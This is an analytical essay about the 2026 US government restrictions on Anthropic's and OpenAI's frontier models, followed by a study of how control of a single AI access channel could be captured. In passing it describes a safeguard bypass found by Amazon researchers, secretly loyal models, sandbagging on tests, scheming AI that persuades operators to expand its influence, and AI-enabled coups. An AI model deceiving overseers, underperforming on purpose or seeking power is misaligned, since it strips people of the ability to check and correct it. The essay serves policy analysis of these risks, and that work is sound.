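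The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. But it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right enforceable against the government in court. Officials could therefore look for another law to stop a developer that declined to join, even though declining would break no rule in the order. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it, including the NSA's tests.

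Officials had until 1 August to write the framework. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order, before the framework was finished. Even so, several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

### The directive of 12 June

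On 12 June 2026, the US government sent Anthropic an export control directive, an order under the laws that restrict which technology foreigners may get. Anthropic said that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. The directive would have allowed Americans to keep using both models.

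Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, which was the only way to be sure of complying that evening. It later explained that the directive took effect immediately and that it could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. It said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and a nationality check caught 99%, a million would still get through, and each might count as a breach.

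The government had decided who must lose access, but Americans lost it too because the company had no check on users' nationality. Developers may add such checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to clients, recommends that AI developers and their customers consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls can obey the next directive without disrupting Americans' access, which would also make that directive easier to issue.

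### The alleged flaw

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is also one of the cloud providers that offer Anthropic's models. Amazon told Fox Business that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details.

Administration officials and a source close to Anthropic gave Fox Business conflicting accounts of nearly everything that followed. Anthropic also gave its view of the flaw in its own statements.

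| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| What did the bypass open up? | The full hacking abilities of the more advanced model | Routine defensive work that weaker models can also do |
| How did Anthropic respond? | It brushed off the first concerns | It got no details and never refused to fix anything |
| Could officials reach Dario Amodei, its chief executive? | The company said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
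| What did the government first ask for? | That the company fix the problem | That it take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes |

Anthropic's claim about the flaw is the easiest to check. It tried the tasks in Amazon's report on other models and says that many less capable ones found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could do that too. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone who has the report can repeat the test. Its first statement had mentioned only the discovery of known, minor flaws, not the code.

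The test established that the tasks in the report were harmless, but a cautious official could still worry that a trick for getting one blocked task past a classifier might also work for a worse one. Anthropic says nobody has found a universal jailbreak, a method that opens a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it expects that someone eventually will. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the department thought highly of the safeguards that another part had treated as a reason to restrict the model.

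### Law, motive and the case for intervening

Anthropic called the directive legal and obeyed it, but objected to the procedure. The letter gave no specific reason, and the company had by then received only verbal evidence. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is set out in law, open, fair and based on technical facts.

The legal basis was export control. The executive order could hardly have provided that basis, since it rules out reading its section on frontier models as permission for a compulsory licence. But Anthropic still couldn't offer the two models to foreigners again until the Commerce Department agreed, which is much like needing a licence.

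Some people saw politics behind the directive. The Philadelphia Inquirer headlined its report *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Amodei had also resisted other demands from the administration, reportedly including a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

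This history is consistent with a grudge, but also with officials sincerely believing that the company was careless and no longer trusting it, which is how a senior official explained the directive to Fox Business. The administration then lifted the controls after 18 days and later asked OpenAI to limit a release too, both of which count against a purely political explanation. But it made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas it had given Anthropic an order after a launch. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding. Written reasons would have helped the government as much as the company, because officials with a sound motive had no good way to prove it.

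There is a case for some government role whether or not officials were right in June. A developer earns money from a release, while much of the harm from a bad one falls on hospitals, banks and power companies that never agreed to the risk. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had more reason than usual to keep its best product on sale. A government may also know of attacks that the developer hasn't heard about. A month's head start lets selected defenders repair their systems before attackers have the same tool.

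That argument supports giving someone independent of the developer the power to delay or restrict a release. It gives much less support to a 90-minute deadline, if the source close to Anthropic described the call correctly.

### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of US organisations. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number at around 100, and Bove adds that they included federal agencies. Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, stayed off until 1 July, the day after the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. A plausible reason for this order is that officials could review a list of around 100 organisations, but nobody could list everyone who would use Fable 5.

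To restore access to Fable 5, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so some programmers could find the model less helpful in July than in early June. The government had therefore influenced what the service withholds from its users, which is a separate power from deciding who can use it.

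Anthropic also made broader commitments:

- to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic's own staff helping the testers;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them;
- to provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

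Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so not all of it was a concession to get the models back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the ban after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget.

Anthropic was in a weak position to bargain because each day offline frustrated paying customers and, as Bove notes, open hostility with the government could have interfered with the share sale. The government could wait more comfortably. The power to cut access can therefore give its holder influence over matters outside the original order, such as how a company uses its computing power. Bove also points out that the government could still turn the models off again whenever it chose.

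Access to Mythos 5 returned unevenly. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. A foreign partner that Anthropic had already chosen still had to wait for the government's approval.

### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

While Anthropic was negotiating, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad launch of its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) also cites The Information's report on a memo to employees in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had told the government that a limited rollout was "not our preferred long term model".

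Accounts differ on who chose the first users. Semafor described them as government-approved, and the Miami Herald reported that OpenAI had agreed to approve access one customer at a time. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, quotes OpenAI's announcement, in which the company said that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and had shared their participation with the government. Telling officials about a customer is different from asking their permission, but if those officials can delay the whole launch, the company has a good reason to drop any customer they dislike, even without a formal refusal.

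OpenAI complied with a request, and no directive like Anthropic's is on record. Fear of being treated like its rival can't fully explain this, because Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's suspension. In Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*, OpenAI says that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. It also correctly expected broader availability within weeks. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress. The think tank argues that this formalised government approval of frontier releases.

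### The July dispute over who decides

In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web's account of this report, the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval from then on. One source said a new programme called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of access decisions. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for information about software flaws, and it appears to be the one that the June order required officials to create. That part of the order does not mention choosing who may use a model.

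A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. That is hard to reconcile with a post by Lutnick less than three weeks earlier. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

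The official's statement could still be accurate in the narrow sense that no published rule requires a developer to get approval before a release. But a developer that releases without first talking to the government knows that a directive may follow, as one did in June. The Next Web concludes that the government had acquired "de facto distribution authority over frontier AI". The June directive is good evidence that the government can stop distribution. The claim that it reviews partner lists name by name depends mostly on anonymous sources, and Quartz (2026) says that Gold Eagle would have a role in choosing partners, which suggests that the programme hadn't yet started doing so.

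### A framework that outsiders can't read

On 4 August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House and agreed to the voluntary framework. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported the same day that the administration had no plans to publish it. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covers, what thresholds it uses, or who the trusted partners are. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the framework was still unpublished and also asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

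Google, OpenAI and Anthropic read a draft in late July and suggested changes, according to a Politico report that Fortune (2026) cites. A White House official told Politico that the administration was talking to many more companies. But a small developer outside those talks could face rules that it has never seen and that its largest competitors helped edit.

The NSA has good reasons to keep its hacking tests secret. If they were published, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and so escape the label, and attackers might also learn from them what to try. Neither reason applies to the rules on who may become a trusted partner or how to appeal. Learner drivers know what they need to learn and who decides whether they pass, even though they don't know the exact route of the test.

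A few details have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinionated, second-hand account of reporting by Axios, says that open-source models are exempt from review, and that models under review will be kept in secure environments where several officials can use them, while the developer's own employees face limits for 30 days. If this is accurate, it is the closest that the events of 2026 come to a single channel, since a few officials could have fuller access to a model than the people who built it, though only for a month.

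Critics with quite different politics have objected to the administration's approach. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration about its "unpredictable approach", citing both the June directive and the GPT-5.6 request. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of recklessness the day after the directive, but by the end of June was warning that restricting access to the best American models endangered the country's strategy. The senators wanted a consistent policy and Sacks wanted fewer restrictions, so a stable rule that satisfied one might well not satisfy the other.

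Cutting access raises the question of whether other countries can rely on American models. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) notes that the administration has a programme to sell American AI systems to allies. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, argues that the June directive hurt this effort when other countries already wanted their own AI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that such volatility undermines international work on AI safety. An ally that has lost access once has a reason to build or buy a second system, which works against the aim of having one well-guarded channel.

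### The same order at a single channel

If the trade ministry sent the example facility a directive like the one of 12 June, the director could apply it exactly as written. Everyone who enters the building shows a passport, and every request has a named sender, so the facility could exclude foreigners by the evening and keep working for everyone else.

This is better for citizens than what happened to Anthropic's customers, but it also makes exclusion easier. In June, a rule aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too, which gave many of them a reason to want it lifted. At the example facility, a government could exclude one country, one university or one troublesome ministry without anyone else noticing.

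A rule about nationality can also disable the facility's safeguards. Suppose two of the five keyholders are foreign and lose their places. If the quorum stays at three, all three remaining keyholders must agree. At the error rates used earlier, the share of good requests that fail rises from about 0.9% to 27%. Lowering the quorum to two would cut that to 2.8%, but about six times as many bad requests would get through as under the original three-of-five rule. If three keyholders were foreign, the facility couldn't approve anything until somebody appointed replacements, and whoever appointed them would gain considerable influence.

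A full suspension at a single channel would probably do more damage than the 2026 cases suggest. Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available throughout June, so a company that had been using Fable 5 to look for flaws in its software could switch to an older model the same day and lose only some quality. There were also alternatives from outside the United States. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which The Next Web says matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. The health ministry has no alternative to the example facility. If an order closes the facility, work on the six vaccine designs stops unless the ministry still employs people who can do it unaided.

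That dependence might also make a government hesitate. Suspending a three-day-old product is a smaller step than switching off a system that every hospital uses, and we can't tell from the events of 2026 whether officials would take the larger step as quickly.

Users had very little recourse in June. The directive went to Anthropic, and its customers learned of it when the models became unavailable. They could complain to the company, which agreed with them but could do nothing, or to the government, which had not given anyone its reasons in writing. At the example facility, the health ministry could appeal to the director, who might know no more than the ministry did.

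People need to know why they were refused so they can work out what to change. If the keyholders refuse the vaccine question because the answer might explain how the virus spreads, the ministry can ask for a ranking without an explanation. If they cite only national security, the ministry has to guess what to change. Anthropic tested the Amazon report's claims on other models and built a classifier to block the technique, but only after it saw the report. The letter alone did not contain enough information to do either.

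Anthropic could also speak publicly, and it published its objections the day the directive arrived, so outsiders could compare its account with the government's. The director of the example facility answers to the same government that would issue the order, and might say nothing. Having a separate company own the model would help if the company stood to lose money from a bad order and were free to publish it, but not if the order came with a ban on discussing it.

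Anthropic reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but it obeyed the directive, and OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6, so neither case shows what happens when a facility's operator defies a binding order. A director who ignored the trade ministry could keep the terminals running until somebody cut the power or arrested the staff. This ability would be a useful safeguard if the order was unlawful, but a serious danger if the order was lawful and the system was out of control.

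Foreign governments had no formal part in these decisions. Anthropic says the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the June directive treated British citizens like all other foreigners. Several countries could jointly pay for the example facility and each appoint a keyholder, but the building would still be in one of those countries, whose police could reach it first.

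## How control of the channel can be captured

Capture is the use of control over the channel for ends other than those its founders set it up to serve. Unlike an outage or a theft, it doesn't require anything to break. Suppose the example facility's doors lock, its log is complete and nobody has stolen the weights, but the director is using the AI to keep his party in power. The facility's defences help him, because the walls that keep out spies also keep out auditors and journalists.

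What counts as capture depends on the purpose the founders wrote down. If the charter limits the facility to public health, a question about the opposition's election campaign is plainly outside that purpose. If the only purpose in the charter is "the national interest", a president could claim that his own re-election qualifies. Capture isn't always harmful, since somebody could divert a channel to a purpose that most people would support.

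Someone who captures the channel can use it in four main ways: to shut out rivals, watch what other people ask, alter the answers those people get, and keep the system's best capabilities for their own use.

### How governments used the SWIFT payments network

Governments have already shut out rivals and monitored other people's traffic on a network that private companies built for another purpose. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how in *Weaponized Interdependence*. International networks for money, goods and information tend to grow around a few hubs that have far more connections than other points. A state that controls a hub can limit or penalise other people's use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building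 in which one or a few people could easily observe everyone else.

One of their two main examples is SWIFT, the service through which banks send each other payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. By 2016 nearly all the banks depended on SWIFT as their common hub, and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries were sending over 6.5 billion messages a year through it.

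In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked SWIFT for access to its records. SWIFT refused, arguing that it only carried messages, like a telephone company. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury decided it could legally force SWIFT to hand over data. SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia, and for years it secretly helped US investigators trace terrorists' money. Some European politicians objected on civil liberties grounds, but the European Commission later called the programme important and efficient. This was capture by the definition used here, because the banks had built SWIFT to send payments, though many people thought tracing terrorists' money was a good use of it.

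Iran's experience shows the chokepoint effect. Nineteen Iranian banks were using SWIFT in 2010. In early 2012, a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself if it kept serving them. The European Union then banned financial messaging services to the targeted banks, and SWIFT disconnected them. Reconnection became a key part of the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. When the United States left the deal in 2018, the EU opposed cutting Iran off again. SWIFT removed key Iranian institutions anyway, saying publicly that it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

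To control a hub inside its borders, a state needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman point out that the United States could obtain data from the internet companies on its territory but had no domestic institutions for making them cut off other countries. Its officials also thought that an open internet served American interests. Depending on its laws, then, a government might be able to watch the users of an AI facility but not exclude them, or the reverse.

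SWIFT became a hub by accident, as more banks joined because others already had. Whoever captured a single channel to an AI system would be in a stronger position than whoever captured SWIFT, because the channel's founders deliberately make it a hub and close the alternatives.

### Shutting out rivals

At the example facility, whoever controls the access authority can create a chokepoint. Someone who captured the authority could refuse requests from a university that has criticised the government, a company that competes with a friend's, or an opposition party that wants help checking the budget. They could also block a request without openly refusing it, by repeatedly asking for more details or leaving it in the queue indefinitely.

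A captor may gain more by threatening to refuse requests than by refusing them. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. The director who controls the channel might approve everything the health ministry asks for but hint that its vaccine work would go faster if the minister supported his budget, leaving no refusal for anyone to investigate.

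Outsiders would have trouble proving bias even from actual refusals. Suppose the facility normally refuses 20% of requests and has refused all three from one university. The chance of this happening by bad luck is only 0.2³, or 0.8%, but if a hundred institutions each sent three requests, about one of them would get three refusals by bad luck alone. To tell bias from bad luck, the university would need to know what others had asked for and why the facility refused them, and the captor controls those records.

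### Watching what other people ask

A question can be valuable even to someone who never sees the answer. The health ministry's request shows which disease it is worried about and which six vaccine designs it is considering, and a drug company's investors would pay well to know both. If the opposition asks how a new tax would affect farmers, the government learns what the opposition plans to campaign on. Refusing to answer doesn't undo this, because the asker has already revealed what they wanted to know.

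Everyone who uses the system has to reveal their questions to the same few people. With several competing services, a ministry that distrusted one could use another, and no single company would see what all the ministries were asking. At the example facility, someone who has captured the channel can compare the questions. If the defence ministry asks about fuel supplies in a border region the same week that the health ministry asks about treating burns, he may guess that the government is preparing for fighting there, even though neither ministry meant to reveal it.

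The facility's log makes this much easier because, besides letting a reviewer check the operator, it is a searchable record of everyone's plans. Farrell and Newman note that European privacy laws limit how much data internet providers may collect or store, which makes it harder for European governments to exploit the panopticon effect. The founders could similarly delete each log entry after 30 days. A captor would then find only a month of questions, but a reviewer who learned that a year-old answer was wrong couldn't check whether somebody had altered it.

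The founders also have to decide where to keep copies of the log. SWIFT was based in Belgium, but the copy of its data in Virginia helped the US Treasury obtain it. If the example facility keeps a backup of its log in an allied country, that country's courts may be able to demand it.

### Altering the answers

The Greek historian Herodotus repeats an Athenian story that an exiled family bribed the priestess at Delphi to tell every Spartan who consulted the oracle to free Athens from its tyrants. The Spartans were friends of those tyrants, but after hearing the same command repeatedly, they sent an army.

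*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, uses the case of Grok 3, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to illustrate how much depends on the system prompt. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a model receives before each user's question. According to press reports that an xAI engineer seemed to confirm, Grok's prompt at one point included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The person who changed the prompt didn't need to alter the model or edit any individual answer.

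The health ministry can't check the answer to its vaccine question by asking a rival company's model, as a Grok user could with their own question. If a captor swaps the first and second designs on the list because a friend owns shares in the second, the ministry will still get a sensible ranking with good reasons for it. If the second design works, nobody will look for the alteration.

Altered answers are most dangerous when many people rely on the same source. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which officers hack the AI adviser that most of their country's military uses and make it tell all its users at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Real coups have often succeeded because potential opponents thought resistance was hopeless. If the military had used several advisers from different companies, some of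 its members would have received conflicting advice and had a reason to wait.

### Keeping the best capabilities

A captor can also let everyone use the system while keeping a better version for himself. Stix and colleagues distinguish three groups who might have access to a model before the public does: a whole company, selected teams, or a few leaders. Giving fewer people access lowers the risk that one of them misuses the model, but it also leaves fewer people who know what the model can do and what the others are using it for. If only the leaders have access and everyone has signed a strict confidentiality agreement, there may be almost no oversight.

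Leaders may have respectable reasons for wanting unrestricted, unmonitored access to an AI system. Davidson and colleagues expect that a chief executive could demand it to save time or reduce legal risk, and that a head of state could cite national security. Employees would find it hard to refuse either leader.

The director of the example facility might not need a different model, because he could give his own questions more computing power. Extra computing power for each question raised the score of OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, on a mathematics competition from about 20% to about 80%. The health ministry would be using the same model and still get much worse answers. It couldn't easily discover this, because it has never seen what the model can do with more computing power.

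### From privileged access to seizing power

Davidson and colleagues argue that control over advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Their argument rests on roughly four premises:

1. AI becomes better than the best human experts at work that is useful for seizing power, such as designing weapons, planning, persuading and hacking.
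2. A few people have far better access to it than everyone else.
3. The AI can replace many of the human helpers that a coup leader would otherwise need.
4. Nobody notices in time, or those who notice can't stop it.

In April 2025, they wrote that AI would need abilities far beyond those of existing systems. Some evidence since then suggests progress toward those abilities. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at hacking, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did. But neither result shows whether a model could plan a successful seizure of power.

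To estimate how much labour such a system could provide, Davidson and colleagues assume that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ calculations a second. They cite estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies of an expert, each working day and night. The range is so wide because nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

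At the example facility, the terminal room would slow the captor down, since he could read only so many pages a day. But he may not need many, because the system could work on one question for a month inside the building and then print a ten-page plan.

Davidson and colleagues argue that access to powerful AI will become unequal. They expect the number of leading developers to shrink as training becomes more expensive, or because a government merges them, and they expect access within each developer to narrow as AI replaces its researchers. A single channel would create the same inequality by design, without either change, at least if no rival has a comparable system. This is one reason Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks require it. Forethought's note on a single Western project gave similar advice.

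Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and those people could refuse. In 1973, two senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon, although a third then did it. Suppose a plot needs 100 helpers and each has a 5% chance of refusing and reporting it. The chance that none does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI lets the leader manage with five helpers, the chance rises to about 77%. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that helpers decide independently, which they often don't, because one refusal may encourage others.

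Some coups have needed very few people. Davidson and colleagues mention one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 that used 60 troops, and one in Ghana in 1981 that used ten. Such coups can work if the rest of the army stays in its barracks. A leader with AI-controlled robots and drones wouldn't have to rely on that, because the machines could replace soldiers who refused to join and fight those who resisted.

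This part of the argument applies less well to a strict single channel. An AI that can only answer questions can't patrol a capital or run a tax office. Someone who captures the channel can get a brilliant plan from it but still needs people to carry the plan out, and any of them may refuse. The danger grows if the AI's answers include software or designs for machines that run outside the facility, such as drones for an army.

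### Loyalties that nobody can see

Davidson and colleagues worry that an AI could be made to serve one person, either openly or secretly. The loyalty would be open if, for example, a president demanded that government systems put his instructions ahead of everything except minimal legal checks. A secretly loyal system would appear to serve everyone but work for one person whenever that mattered.

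A chief executive could order the company's AI systems to build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model could then help build the same loyalty into its successor, and so on, until a model with that loyalty was designing weapons for the army. The people who ran the later models might know nothing about it.

Somebody could capture the example facility without entering it if the AI system were secretly loyal to them. The keyholders would approve the right requests, the operator would type them correctly, and the reviewer would pass on every word of the replies. Most of the answers would be honest, but if the government asked whether to investigate the company that trained the model, the answer would be subtly wrong.

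Training a leading model to hide its aims isn't easy today. Researchers have trained models to do this, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception as basic and easy to discover. The training would also take a lot of technical work, which coworkers would probably notice. Davidson and colleagues expect both obstacles to shrink if AI takes over most of the work of developing AI.

Whether auditors could detect a secret loyalty depends partly on what they can examine. In an experiment that Davidson and colleagues cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. The teams that could study the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model failed. An outside auditor at the terminal room of a single channel would be in much the same position as that last team. Letting the auditor see the training data would help, but it would also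 give an outsider some of the facility's most closely guarded information.

A government with several independent AI developers could use one company's system to check another's for secret loyalties. If only one developer has a very advanced system, there may be nobody else with the skill to audit it, and the developer's own AI auditor might share any secret loyalty the system has.

### How power could grow unnoticed

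Stix and colleagues explain how a group could gain a great deal of power before outsiders know about it. A company that uses its best AI to speed up its own research gets a better AI, which speeds up the research further. The company then has less reason to sell access, and releasing the AI would show competitors what it can do, so the public sees only older products. By the time the company's advantage becomes visible, it may be too large for a parliament or regulator to deal with, and it could disrupt democratic institutions gradually or suddenly.

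A single channel would make the secrecy worse, because only a few operators would use the model and everyone else would have to rely on the director's account of it. When a company sells a model online, millions of users discover what it can do, including things the company would prefer not to disclose. Davidson and colleagues add that a leader could tell a loyal model to do badly on tests, so even an official inspection might underestimate what it can do.

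This is a prediction based on incentives, not a finding about any company. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how AI companies use their unreleased models. This lack of information supports their request for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that anyone is secretly gathering power.

Capture could also begin without a plot. Davidson and colleagues think that the most plausible captors at first want only a little more power. Suppose the director of the example facility asks for a terminal that bypasses the log, because a leaked question nearly caused a diplomatic incident. A year later he uses it to prepare for a budget meeting, and then to draft a speech for the minister who appointed him. Before an election, the minister asks whether the system could help with that too. The director can justify each small step to himself, and he may never have decided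 to capture anything.

### Who could capture the channel

The possible captors start from different positions, so they need different things and leave different traces. The table applies to the example facility, except that we assume a company trained the AI.

| Captor | What they would need | What outsiders might notice |
|---|---|---|
| An operator | Time at the terminal without a careful witness | A printed answer that doesn't match the log |
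| The director | Keyholders and a reviewer who won't oppose him | Odd patterns of refusal, or staff who resign |
| The head of the company | Control over how the company trains the model | Computing power that the company can't account for |
| The government | Control over appointments, or a secret legal order | New keyholders, or critics who lose access |
| A foreign intelligence service | A recruit inside, or access to a copy of the log | A foreign state that seems to know the country's plans |
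| The AI system itself | Aims of its own, and people who trust its answers | Advice that keeps increasing the system's influence |

An operator is the easiest of these people to catch and can do the least. He can change answers or slip in questions of his own, but he can't exclude anyone or stop a reviewer from reading the log. He is most likely to succeed when everybody trusts him, because then nobody compares the log with the page.

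The director can use the channel in all four ways, but he needs other people's cooperation or silence. If he can dismiss the reviewer and override the keyholders, he needs very little of either. Resignations would be the clearest warning if the people who leave are free to say why.

The head of the company has less control over the facility's daily work but more over the model. He could insert a secret loyalty before the model reaches the facility, and none of the facility's procedures would reveal it. Outsiders could look for heavy use of computing power that the company's stated products and research don't explain, though they would need access to its accounts or data centres.

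A government can capture the channel legally. It might replace three keyholders when their terms end. It might instead order the director to show it everyone's questions and forbid him to mention the order, so that he couldn't object in public, unlike Anthropic in June 2026.

A foreign intelligence service would probably want to monitor the channel, since locking out users or altering the AI's answers might expose it. Davidson and colleagues think major rival states will likely have some people inside each other's leading AI projects. One person who can read the log could be more useful to the service than a stolen model, because the log contains the country's plans.

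The AI system could itself capture the channel without physical control of the site, by persuading an operator or by influencing decisions through answers that nobody has altered. Stix and colleagues use the word "scheming" for an AI that secretly and strategically pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They report that researchers have seen clumsy forms of this in controlled tests. A system that schemed well would by definition be hard to catch. A person who captured the channel might also make the AI more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could seize power with the help of an AI that only seemed loyal, and later lose that power to the AI.

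These captors can work together or use one another. A foreign intelligence service might recruit the operator, and a president might promise the company's head a contract in exchange for a model that favours the president. A safeguard that assumes each captor acts alone could miss both schemes.

### Law, rivals and the dangers of wide access

Governments already control nuclear weapons, armies and tax records, yet stable democracies rarely have coups. This is a good reason to doubt that a monopoly on AI must end in tyranny. The internet example is another, since the United States could have used its position more aggressively, but its laws and its officials' beliefs held it back.

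But laws work because people carry them out. A president who orders an illegal arrest needs police officers to make it, and courts depend on officials who obey their rulings. Davidson and colleagues fear that AI will replace these people. The comparison with existing monopolies is fairly reassuring while the AI only answers questions and people still do everything else, but much less so if AI systems replace the officials and soldiers. The comparison is also stronger evidence against a coup than against lesser kinds of capture, because officials who would never join a coup might still read a rival's questions or delay a critic's request.

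Rivals and open models, which anybody can download and run, also limit a captor's monopoly. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups with fewer resources could often match a leading model one to two years later. The gap can be much shorter. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that The Next Web compared with Fable, came out the month after Fable 5. It kept up on one benchmark, which doesn't measure everything, and the comparison leaves out unreleased models. Still, the comparison suggests that nobody could rely on keeping a monopoly for years at the present pace.

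A short delay could matter more if progress speeds up. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. At that speed, nine times the recent rate, a rival two months behind would be missing what would now take 18 months to achieve. The rival might still catch up two months later, but by then whoever captured the channel could have used the advantage to sabotage the rival or have the government restrict it.

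A slightly weaker model could still help the health ministry check the facility's answers. If an open model ranks the six vaccine designs in a completely different order, the ministry has reason to ask questions. But a captor could easily reply that the facility's AI disagrees because it is better. The comparison would expose a crude alteration more easily than a swap between two designs of nearly equal merit.

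Giving everyone access to the best system would prevent this kind of monopoly, but it would also give terrorists access. Davidson and colleagues accept that the public shouldn't have AI that can design advanced weapons, but they think most other capabilities could be public with little risk. They think help with political strategy should usually be shared widely, because it is mostly useful and a monopoly on it is dangerous. If the example facility reserved only its most dangerous work for a small group, whoever captured the channel would lose much of their power over ordinary users. They would keep their advantage in weapons, where outsiders would find it hardest to check what they were doing.

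## Ways to divide control of the channel

The director of the example facility comes close to holding all four powers over the channel. He accepts or rejects requests before the keyholders see them, he employs the people who read and edit the answers, and he can order a shutdown. The founders could make capture harder by giving these powers to bodies that don't answer to him or to one another.

### Four bodies and one request

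The division could look like this:

- An access board, consisting of the five keyholders, approves users and purposes. Five different institutions appoint one keyholder each.
- A site agency, led by the director, runs the building and employs the operators and the reviewer.
- A records office, which answers to parliament, keeps the log.
- A safety commission, whose members the judges appoint, can order a shutdown at any time. It can't restart the system without the board's agreement.

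The health ministry's question about its six vaccine designs would then pass through five steps:

1. The ministry applies to the access board and sends a copy to the records office, which gives the application a number. If the board never replies, the records office knows.
2. The board approves the purpose under its quorum rule and tells the site agency. The agency may not put a question to the system without an approved number.
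3. The operator types the question. A device that the records office controls copies the question, the full reply and the amount of computing power it took, before anyone at the site can change them.
4. The reviewer strikes out a paragraph that could help somebody build a weapon, and marks the gap on the page.
5. The ministry receives the page and sends a copy to the records office, which confirms that it matches the reply apart from the marked gap.

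If an operator swapped two designs, the page he produced wouldn't match the reply. If the director asked a private question, the log would contain an exchange without a number. The log would also show if he gave his own questions a hundred times more computing power than the ministry's. If a board refused every request from a critical university, the records office could compare those refusals with how the board treated similar applicants.

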